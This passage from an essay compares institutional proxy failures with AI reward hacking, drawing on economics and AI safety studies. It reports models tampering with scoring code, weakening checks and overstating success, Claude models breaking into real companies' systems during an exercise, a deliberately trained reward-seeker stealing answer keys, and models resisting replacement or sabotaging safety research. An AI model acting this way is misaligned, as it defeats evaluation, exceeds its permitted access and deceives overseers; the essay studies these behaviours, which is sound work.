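In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the cause produces its effect in the system they can study. They then compare that system with the target system only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter. Sometimes comparing a late step is enough, because any important earlier difference should show up there.

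One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The liver converts aflatoxin into a compound that can damage DNA. Mice have an enzyme that neutralizes this compound much more effectively than rats or humans can. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers can learn this without first measuring how much cancer aflatoxin causes in people.

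The same method gives different answers for different institutional failures. When a Chicago teacher altered answer sheets, the school system had rewarded high scores, the teacher had a chance to change answers unseen, and the teacher preferred a false high score to an honest low one. An AI system could easily face a similar reward and opportunity, but the preference is the step most likely to differ. Finding more teachers who cheated would not help us compare their preference with an AI system's.

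Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories had no such preference; careless methods spread by inheritance. Training also makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not anyone wants its side effects, so we should compare how the two are scored. If the people or programs grading an AI system give higher grades to quick, confident answers than to careful ones, much as the simulated journals in effect rewarded careless work, the resemblance is close. It is still a resemblance to a simulation rather than to real laboratories. Developers can find out whether the grading favours careless answers by thoroughly checking a sample of highly graded ones.

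The failure of the heartbeat drugs depended even less on the motives of the people giving the treatment. Doctors mistook a sign of danger for a cause of it, and the designer of a welfare score could likewise mistake weekly contacts, a sign of friendship, for a cause of it. Medicine and AI systems may differ more in how easily the mistake can be corrected, since friendships are harder to count than deaths.

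ACCORD is harder to use because nobody established how the intensive treatment did harm, so we have no sequence of steps to compare with an AI system. It is a reason for caution about optimizing a useful measure hard, but it doesn't let us predict that a particular welfare measure will fail.

Steel's method has limits here too. Biologists can isolate a liver enzyme and measure what it does, but a developer may not know which of several possible aims a model has learned. Tracing known mechanisms also cannot reveal a kind of failure that no institution has had.

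### Is proxy failure one phenomenon?

If all these failures have the same underlying cause, much of this comparison may be unnecessary. John and colleagues make the strongest case for a shared cause. They argue that brains, markets, animal evolution and machine learning, as well as public institutions, are all prone to what they call proxy failure, which requires neither intention nor awareness. By "failure" they mean that a measure diverges from its goal, not that it becomes useless.

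In their account, a pressure towards failure arises when something rewards or selects people, behaviours or traits according to a measure, and the system is complex enough that ways of raising the measure differ in how well they serve the goal. In the tutoring service, good arithmetic teaching raises both scores and learning, practice with past papers raises only scores, and essay lessons raise only learning. The owner rewards scores to encourage more good arithmetic teaching, but the reward also encourages practice with past papers, possibly at the expense of essay lessons.

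Drug addiction is their most striking example that involves no schemer. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is, and strengthens the patterns of activity that lead to valuable actions. Many addictive drugs raise the signal directly. The brain then strengthens patterns that lead to more drug use, even as the person's health declines. These patterns have no interests and cannot scheme. Similarly, some female fish prefer redder males, whose colour usually indicates good health, and males of some species have evolved a red pigment that takes fewer resources to produce.

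Both conditions would hold for an AI system trained to raise a welfare score. Training would reinforce whatever raised the score, and the system could increase contacts per week in many ways without strengthening a friendship. If John and colleagues are right, we should expect pressure towards failure even if the system has no interests of its own.

That prediction is weaker than it may seem, because John and colleagues say that pressure does not guarantee failure. They suggest that greater complexity makes divergence more likely, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. Their evidence also shares the wider literature's reporting bias. In their main table they collect claimed failures from many fields, but they have no comparable collection of measures that held up, although they discuss some signals in nature that are hard to fake.

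The journal published about 20 commentaries with the article, and some disputed how widely its argument applies. One pointed out that people constantly use proxies in simple rules of thumb, and that the feedback John and colleagues describe does not make those rules fail. It suggested that the rules may keep working because goals are aligned, whereas proxy failure involves a conflict between the regulator, which uses the measure, and the agents it regulates. If so, the institutional record would be poor evidence about an AI system that had no conflicting goals. But not every failure of this kind requires a conflict, because the honest tutors who taught from past papers wanted the same thing as the owner.

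Another commentary denied that two of the animal examples were failures. In one, newborn marsupials race to reach a limited number of teats, which John and colleagues argue favours strong forearms over general health. Such disputes are hard to settle because evolution, unlike a hospital or an AI developer, has no stated goal to compare with the result.

A third commentary argued that universities have a more advanced form of the problem than the article describes, in which different groups make each other's measures worse and outsiders exploit them. Other commentaries accepted the framework, and one applied it to the study of animal welfare. These responses suggest that the account is useful for noticing a risk but too general for estimating its size.

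According to John and colleagues, pressure on whoever relies on a misleading measure limits the damage, and they expect failures to last longer in institutions that face little such pressure. A company that rewards its staff for a misleading number, for example, may lose money and have to change the number or close. For an AI system that maximizes a welfare score, the damage would then depend largely on whether the people it affects can tell when the score is wrong and make someone change it. They might notice within weeks that their friendships were getting worse, but a small loss of life expectancy could go unnoticed for decades.

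## Does a single learned optimizer have anything like a subordinate's self-interest?

The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets had salaries, reputations and lives outside school, and cared about them before anyone set a target. A learned optimizer has none of these when its training starts, so it might have no reason of its own to want a false high score. Yet AI systems have also cheated to raise their scores, sometimes when they could state that their users would object. Either this kind of cheating doesn't require self-interest, or training can produce something like it.

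### What a subordinate brings to the job

In economists' models, a subordinate usually starts with interests of their own, dislikes effort, knows things the principal doesn't, cares about pay and career, and works under a contract that courts will enforce. An AI system has only some of these features.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human agents have their own aims, so an employer has to give them a reason to serve his. An AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer chooses it. But the system learns from a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and this may differ from what the designer wants. Once training begins, the system can score well at the designer's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for one that would manipulate people or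 rewrite its own reward function. The weak sense is so broad that it almost covers a thermostat with a faulty thermometer.

A subordinate's dislike of effort matters a lot in the standard models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one-third to two-thirds, and any other find is worth $500. On a flat wage the miner shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

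Nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to the miner's tiredness. The model has a limited amount of computation for each task, so work on one part can leave less for another. That forces a choice between the parts but gives the model no reason to avoid work altogether. If developers gave higher scores to shorter answers, the scoring might teach the model to stop early, which would look like laziness.

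An AI system has hidden information. Rauba and colleagues write about teams of AI agents, but most of their points also apply to a single agent. It may have read documents that its user hasn't, its billions of parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanations may leave out the reasoning that produced an answer. Unlike employers, though, developers can return a model to any point in a task, change one fact and see whether it acts differently.

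A model earns no wage and has no career. The nearest thing to pay is the score it receives in training, although it can't spend this score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses an AI that wants developers to deploy it regardless of its reward, which is closer to wanting a career. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying some unintended wants. If a system wanted a high score from a grader, for example, developers could give it one using very few resources. Employers also satisfy workers' wants by paying wages, but they know that workers want money, whereas a developer might have to guess what a model wants.

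Contracts are never complete, and human agents fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a mover for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in the way, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

The robot in this example might not know that people mind when someone breaks their vase, but a current language model does. It may still lack whatever makes the unwritten term binding on the human mover. Training can substitute for this by lowering the model's score when something breaks, but only if the graders notice the breakage.

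### Hanson's challenge

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at pursuing easily measured goals, until people gradually lose control of society. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this is an agency problem, and that economists have long studied such problems.

Agents can earn "rents", meaning more than they would need to do the job, because principals can't see everything their agents know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If work worth 100 loses 10 to these problems, twice as much work should be worth 200 and lose 20, so the principal still gains. He knew of nothing in the literature to suggest that smarter agents leave their principals worse off. The models typically assume perfectly rational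 agents, which are as smart as agents can be, and the losses are still modest. He also gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ones.

Hanson concluded that those who say AI is radically different bear the burden of argument. Two critics then searched the literature, consulted economists who work on principal-agent models, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that standard models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, but many people worry that an AI system will do something nobody thought of. They added that the models' conclusions depend heavily on details, so results about one kind of job may not transfer to another. They still thought new models could help estimate how much AI systems would gain at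 their principals' expense.

The critics had said Hanson believed that the literature provides strong evidence against very high rents. He corrected them, saying he had made only the claim about the burden of argument. He also dismissed their criticism as generic, since people can complain about any theory's unproven assumptions.

Hanson is right that a large literature deserves some weight, and that his critics did not show that more capable agents are worse. But their complaint is more specific than he allowed. We can't learn how much harm an unforeseen action would do from models in which the principal has already thought of every possible action, however many such models there are.

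Both sides were also discussing agents whose interests diverge from their principals'. In a 2023 paper described in a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson argued that a language model's interests can already diverge from a company's when the company starts using it, because somebody else has usually trained the model, with values the company did not choose. They found that systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple shopping task. Those models are now very old, and the result doesn't show where the divergence came from.

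### Neglect without a private interest

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects untested skills because only the tested ones earn her a bonus. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives similar neglect for an AI system that receives no pay and doesn't mind effort.

In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. Each extra unit of effort on a quality improves it by less than the one before. The designer values every quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the true value of a quality and r the weight that the evaluation gives it. A number between 0 and 1, λ, represents how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real goal. The system then behaves as if the qualities had these weights:

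weight on a measured quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ)w

Suppose an AI tutor takes over from the teacher who had 10 hours to divide between tested skills (t₁) and other skills (t₂). The value of its teaching is still √t₁ + √t₂. If r and w are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for tested skills and 0.5 for the others, so the tutor acts as if it were maximizing √t₁ + 0.5√t₂. This weighted sum is highest when an extra minute adds the same amount to it on either side, so 1/√t₁ = 0.5/√t₂. That makes t₁ four times t₂, so the tutor spends 8 hours on tested skills and 2 on the others. The true value is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

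| λ | Hours on tested skills | Hours on other skills | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses something. But the loss can be tiny. In the table, it is about a seventh of one percent at λ = 0.1, which nobody would notice in a school.

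They also argue that the problem grows without limit as AI systems gain tools, because tools can interact. If every pair matters, a system with ten tools has 55 things to check (the ten tools and their 45 pairs), and a system with twenty tools has 210. A developer who can run three checks per tool would cover 55% of them in the first case and 29% in the second.

Their formulas do not imply that less coverage always does more harm, because much depends on how heavily the score weights the few things it covers. Suppose the tutor teaches 100 equally valuable skills, λ is still 0.5, and the test covers just one skill, with a weight of 1. The tutor spends four times as long on that skill as on any other, but the total value falls by only 0.5%. If the test covers half the skills, with a weight of 1 each, the value falls by about 5%. But if the test covers one skill and gives it a weight of 100,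 so that it carries the whole score, the value falls by about 80%. A welfare score that gave the whole weight of human relationships to contacts per week would resemble this last case, where the loss is largest.

Wang and Huang accept that work on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. This can remove the distortion, not just weaken it as they think. If an hour on tested skills taught as much of the other skills as half an hour of direct lessons in them, the best plan would be to spend all 10 hours on tested skills, which is what the AI tutor would do.

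Their most important assumption is that behaviour partly follows the evaluation. They say that if this were false, alignment training, which aims to make a system do what its designers intend, couldn't work at all. That is a good argument for the weaker claim that training on a score changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that a trained system keeps responding to the score with a strength measured by λ.

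They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. Suppose training has given the AI tutor a fixed habit of spending 8 hours on tested skills. It would do the same whether or not anyone was testing, so the estimate of λ would be zero, yet the pupils would still get only 2 hours of everything else.

Wang and Huang claim only that a system behaves as if it maximized their formula. The same 8 and 2 hours could therefore come from a habit, a desire for high scores, or some further aim that high scores serve. The formula would predict the same neglect in each case, but only the further aim would make the tutor resemble a self-interested subordinate.

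### Cheating by trained systems

Cheating on a test can be easier to see than neglect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores on programming and research tasks by tampering with the scoring code or finding stored answers instead of solving the problems.

Most of METR's examples of cheating came from o3, an OpenAI model. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the entire scoring function. On one task, it eventually cheated in every run. These figures may be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

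The models had nothing to gain from cheating, since METR's scores played no part in their training. METR's explanation is that they had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and kept doing it in a similar setting. METR had also paid people to do the tasks and offered them more money for better scores. It knew of only one case in which a person cheated as the models did. The people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Even so, the people seem to have cheated less than the models, although only the people stood to gain from better scores.

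Ignorance doesn't explain the cheating either. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with the original wording and when asked not to cheat. The figure was 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended, and 70% when it was told that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions solved the problem.

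Models released after o3 have also behaved this way. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that AI agents overstated their success and weakened checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the transcripts, this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

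In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It found no evidence that any of them had a goal beyond the exercise.

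One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the model's work with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An employer might suspect that a person who did this was trying to earn a bonus, but Mythos 5 had only a task and no bonus to earn.

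### A habit of exploiting loopholes

The simplest explanation of such cheating is that training selected for it because exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The model doesn't need to represent the score, just as the careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation didn't need to want more publications.

A harmless case shows that this can happen without the model having any interest in the result. Rogero reports that several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI says it had trained a model with a scoring system meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which spread the habit.

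Such habits can also do harm. Rogero cites an image classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital had taken an X-ray, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An AI system that had learned only to recommend phone calls could fail in the same way. Greater loyalty would not fix either system, because neither has private interests that loyalty could replace.

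### Learning to value the score

A model might instead learn to infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

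The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that required a restricted tool, and the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

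A model that ignored the grader would not do what the grader rewarded in both copies. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from different points in training, all before safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further capabilities training therefore made the model much more responsive to the grader.

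The researchers used invented documents because a model may recognize an instruction about graders as a test and respond to being tested rather than to the instruction. To check the method, they trained other models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. On a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

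This is the best available support for Wang and Huang's assumption, since it shows behaviour changing with beliefs about the score while the task stays the same. The evidence comes from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and the researchers tested only coding and related tasks. Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues report from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

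Cheating and wanting a high score can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will score it. Conversely, a model that cares only about its score may behave perfectly when good behaviour is the easiest way to get a high score.

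Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately produced a model of the second kind in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, it attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The model they started from never made such attacks. But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when a test had no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or win reward beyond the task at hand.

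Hacker-Opus can do serious harm, but unlike a self-interested subordinate, it seems to have no selfish motive once scoring stops. A tutor who cheats for a bonus will still want the money if the owner stops testing, and may look for another way to get it. When nobody was scoring Hacker-Opus, researchers found nothing that it wanted at other people's expense. We could call its desire for a high score an interest, but the designers created that interest by making the score a target. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a system may behave unpredictably without a grader, so Hacker-Opus's good conduct is only weak reassurance about other systems.

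### Managers who adopt the measure

People can also come to pursue a number sincerely. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it "surrogation" when managers act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a company might track customer satisfaction with a survey, and a manager might come to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself. In two experiments, managers were more prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than on several. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that choosing the strategy themselves made managers less prone to it.

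Surrogation seems to come from inattention more than greed. Auburn University's *Why measures often hijack strategic objectives* (2025) reports on a study in which volunteers with some knowledge of business examined strategic goals and measures during brain scans. Their brains were less active when their behaviour suggested surrogation, which one of the researchers described as a mental shortcut. Pay can encourage the shortcut, but a manager who takes it may believe she is doing what the company wants. Making her more loyal would change little, but reminding her what the survey is for might help.

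A model that values its score resembles this manager because in both cases the target has replaced the goal. The resemblance is limited, though, because the manager no longer notices the difference between the survey and her customers, while o3 could describe the difference between its score and its user's intention, and reminders hardly changed its behaviour. The manager would also have little reason to forge survey forms, since she thinks the survey shows how customers feel, whereas Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with the score directly.

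Claude Mythos 5 may be a closer match. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding task, and these copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. The model could interpret the evidence but did so badly while pursuing a goal, roughly as the manager does.

The experiments on pay might suggest measuring friendship in several ways, which helps people partly by reminding them that no single number captures all of it. Training an AI system would combine the measures into one score again, so the reminder might be lost. Several measures would still help if raising them all without improving any friendships were harder than raising just one.

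### Acquiring other goals

A model could also seek high scores as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. This would restore a true conflict of interest because, like the tutor who wants money, the model would have an aim that its designers never made a target, and it would pursue their score only while doing so served that aim. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a model from one that values the score for its own sake, because both respond to what the grader rewards.

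Rauba and colleagues think that AI systems already acquire goals of their own. They cite experiments in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning that someone planned to replace them, or that their goals conflicted with their company's. These results show that a model can act like a threatened employee. But the experimenters wrote the threat into the scenario, and the models were trained on human writing, which includes many stories about how threatened characters behave. The models may have been continuing a familiar story rather than protecting a lasting interest.

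Evidence is mixed on whether models that learn to cheat also misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Sabotaging safety research looks more like pursuing a goal of the model's own than tampering with a score does, because sabotage need not raise the model's score on its task. However, Qi and colleagues, who also work on Claude models, looked for sabotage in Hacker-Opus and did not find it.

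The wider misbehaviour in the 2025 study was apparently not an inevitable result of cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but misbehaved less elsewhere. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this remedy works and that it has gaps. The reason may be that cheating against instructions teaches a model to disregard what people want, whereas with permission it learns only how to do a particular task.

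METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses language closer to that of self-interest. After Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. The motive need not be a goal of the agents' own. Claude Mythos 5 went far outside its exercise, apparently just to complete it.

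So far there is better evidence that models learn loopholes and respond to graders than that they have lasting goals of their own. The weak evidence for such goals is only partly reassuring, because a model that had them might hide them during checks. Suppose an AI system with access to its users' phones maximizes contacts per week. If it has learned a habit of placing pointless calls, developers can correct the habit once they notice it. If it values the count, it may also look for ways to alter the phone records, so developers have to protect those too. If it wants to stay in use, it might strengthen real friendships while its developers decide whether to replace it, and neither a better measure nor secure phone records would reveal that motive.

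## What happens to goods that the list omits or weighs wrongly?

Suppose an AI system has no hidden motive and does exactly what its target describes, but the people who wrote the target left out a good, as UN officials left adult literacy out of the Millennium Development Goals. The system could still harm the missing good if that good uses time, money or attention that the system could put toward the goods it counts.

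### Goods that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several goods, where more of any good is always better. Every good uses some of a limited stock of resources, so beyond a certain point people can have more of one only by having less of another. Each good also has a floor below which it cannot fall. People act on this world through a machine that maximizes a target that includes only some of the goods.

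Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every good missing from the target will be at its floor. Suppose the machine had settled while a missing good, say knowledge, was still above its floor. It could reduce knowledge slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the target names. This would raise the target's value, so that state was not final.

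The proof doesn't assume that the machine has interests of its own, so a perfectly loyal machine that followed the target would produce the same outcome. The proof also holds for any target that rises continuously with each good it includes, whether or not the target is a weighted sum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers count advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement, but not the diversity of the content or the well-being of the community. We can use the same arithmetic for a welfare list. Suppose the value of a person's life is the sum of their friendship, health, knowledge and autonomy. No good can fall below zero, and the squares of the four goods can add up to at most 100. Each further gain in a good therefore uses more resources. Raising a good from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

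The person starts with 2 points each of friendship and health and 6 each of knowledge and autonomy. These total 16 points and use 80 units. The best possible life has 5 points of each good, for a total of 20. The table shows what happens if a system maximizes only friendship and health and takes no more than it needs from the other two goods.

| Friendship, health, knowledge, autonomy | Target | Value of the life |
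|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses the 20 spare units, so nothing is lost. It then takes resources from knowledge and autonomy, which for a while still improves the person's life because friendship and health were scarce. Once all four goods reach 5, every further gain in the target makes the person's life worse. The last step adds only 0.14 to the target but lowers the value of the life by 1.86.

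By the end the target has more than tripled, and the person is 12% worse off than at the start. But someone who started with 1, 1, 5 and 5, a life worth 12, would be better off in the same final state. The theorem establishes what happens to the missing goods, but we need to know more to say whether people lose overall.

### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit, meaning that the machine will eventually push the world below any value we name. Two conditions must hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad, and at least one missing good must be able to fall low enough. They show that the first condition holds, for example, when the goods contribute separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit of a good always takes more than a negligible amount of resources, and the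 benefit from a unit of resources shrinks towards zero as people get more of a good.

Suppose a system maximizes a family's comfort, x, but its target omits savings, y, which can turn into debt. The family's welfare is x + y, and its resources are limited by x² + y ≤ 100. With 5 units of comfort and 75 of savings, the family's welfare is 80. Raising comfort to 20 puts the family 300 in debt and lowers its welfare to −280. At 100 units of comfort, the family owes 9,900, and more comfort would still raise the system's score. If lenders capped the debt at 300, welfare would fall no further than −280.

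Many goods on welfare lists have a lowest possible level. Nobody can have fewer than zero friends, for example. That limits the loss, but life at that level may still be terrible. The loss also depends on how the goods combine. If a good life requires at least some of every good, so that its value is closer to a geometric mean than a sum, the final state in the table is worth nothing. Fletcher left open whether his goods combine this way, so we can't tell from his list alone whether leaving out a good removes 12% of a person's welfare or all of it.

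The result is weaker when goods support each other. Suppose the target includes health but not knowledge, and each point of knowledge adds half a point of health because people who understand their illness manage it better. The rest of health comes from direct care, and the squares of care and knowledge can add up to at most 100. If knowledge had no effect on health, the system would let it fall to zero. With the link, the plan that maximizes health keeps knowledge at about 4.5, roughly half of the 8.3 that would be best for someone who valued health and knowledge equally. If a new drug made patients' understanding unnecessary, the system would again let knowledge fall to zero.

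A good that the list underweights usually does better than one it omits. If the target in the table included all four goods but gave friendship and health twice the weight of the others, the life would be worth 19.0, only 5% below the best. With ten times the weight, it would be worth 15.5.

Small errors in the weights are harmless here only because each good becomes harder to increase as it grows. Suppose instead that a system has 10 hours to divide between two goods, and every hour adds one point to whichever good receives it. A system that maximizes a weighted sum will put all 10 hours into the good with the higher weight, even if the weights are 1.01 and 1. If the true value is √t₁ + √t₂, as in the teacher example, it falls from 4.47 under an even split to 3.16, the same as if the designer had forgotten the other good. More precise weights wouldn't help much. The designer needs a formula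 in which each extra point of a good counts for less than the one before.

### Income and other means to an end

Designers can also go wrong by giving weight to something that is valuable only for what it leads to. Financial well-being is one of the six domains that Ruan and colleagues add together. But VanderWeele's framework, which they build on, treats financial security only as a means of sustaining the other domains.

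*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a simple model to show why this can matter even if the weight is small. An agent starts in an ordinary state, where it receives no reward. At each step it has a small chance of reaching a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, where it receives a large reward, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose the chance of reaching the stepping stone is 1 in 100 and the prize is 20 points. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, one at the stepping stone and one at the goal, so it gains 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by scoring each step at the stepping stone as +1 instead of −1. Moving on now earns about 0.21 a step on average, but staying at the stepping stone earns 1. So the agent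 stays there forever, which is the worst thing it could do by the designer's real standards. Any score above about 0.2, a hundredth of the prize, would have the same effect.

The trap requires a goal that the agent can rarely reach and a means that it can enjoy repeatedly, even though the means is worse than average in itself. Earning money can be such a means. Suppose a woman works long hours in a job she dislikes so that she can take a year off to write a book. Her financial score rises with every month of saving, while she gets the benefit of the book only once. A system that maximizes the total might keep advising her to put off the year. If the designer capped the amount of savings that count, the system would stop urging her to save more, but she would still lose points when she spent her savings on the year off.

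Leaving income off the list would avoid this problem. The system would then protect her income only as far as it served the listed goods, which is probably what most people would want. But those goods may take years to arrive, and designers often reward the means to such goods because early feedback helps a system learn faster.

A system can pick up the same error from people's choices even if nobody writes income into its target. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common methods of inferring values from choices don't distinguish these motives. The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands obsessively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that had learned to value each short success might repeat the first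 exercise indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would leave and the system would get no more reward from them.

### Two algorithms that misallocated care

Health services have already used algorithms with the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This bias did not depend on anyone cheating, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed it.

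The British system for allocating donated livers is closer to an objective list, because it aims to maximize years of life, a good that might be on such a list. Since 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) has given most patients a Transplant Benefit Score for each available liver. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, explain that the score is based on 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. It is the patient's predicted survival time with the transplant minus their predicted survival time without it. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

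The predictions cover only five years because the developers lacked good data on later outcomes. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain how this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 12 years with. A transplant would give the younger patient 32.5 more years and the older one 11. But if the score counts an average of 4.5 years after a transplant for each, the younger patient appears to gain only 2 years and the older one 3.5.

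Years of life after the fifth are in effect an omitted good, and because there aren't enough livers, gaining years that count can mean losing these later years. According to the BBC News article *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer. When Attia and colleagues added a cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease, the patients became less likely to be offered a liver. The algorithm predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer, and about twice as long if the tumour was small. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, real patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than other patients to leave the waiting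 list because they had died or become too ill.

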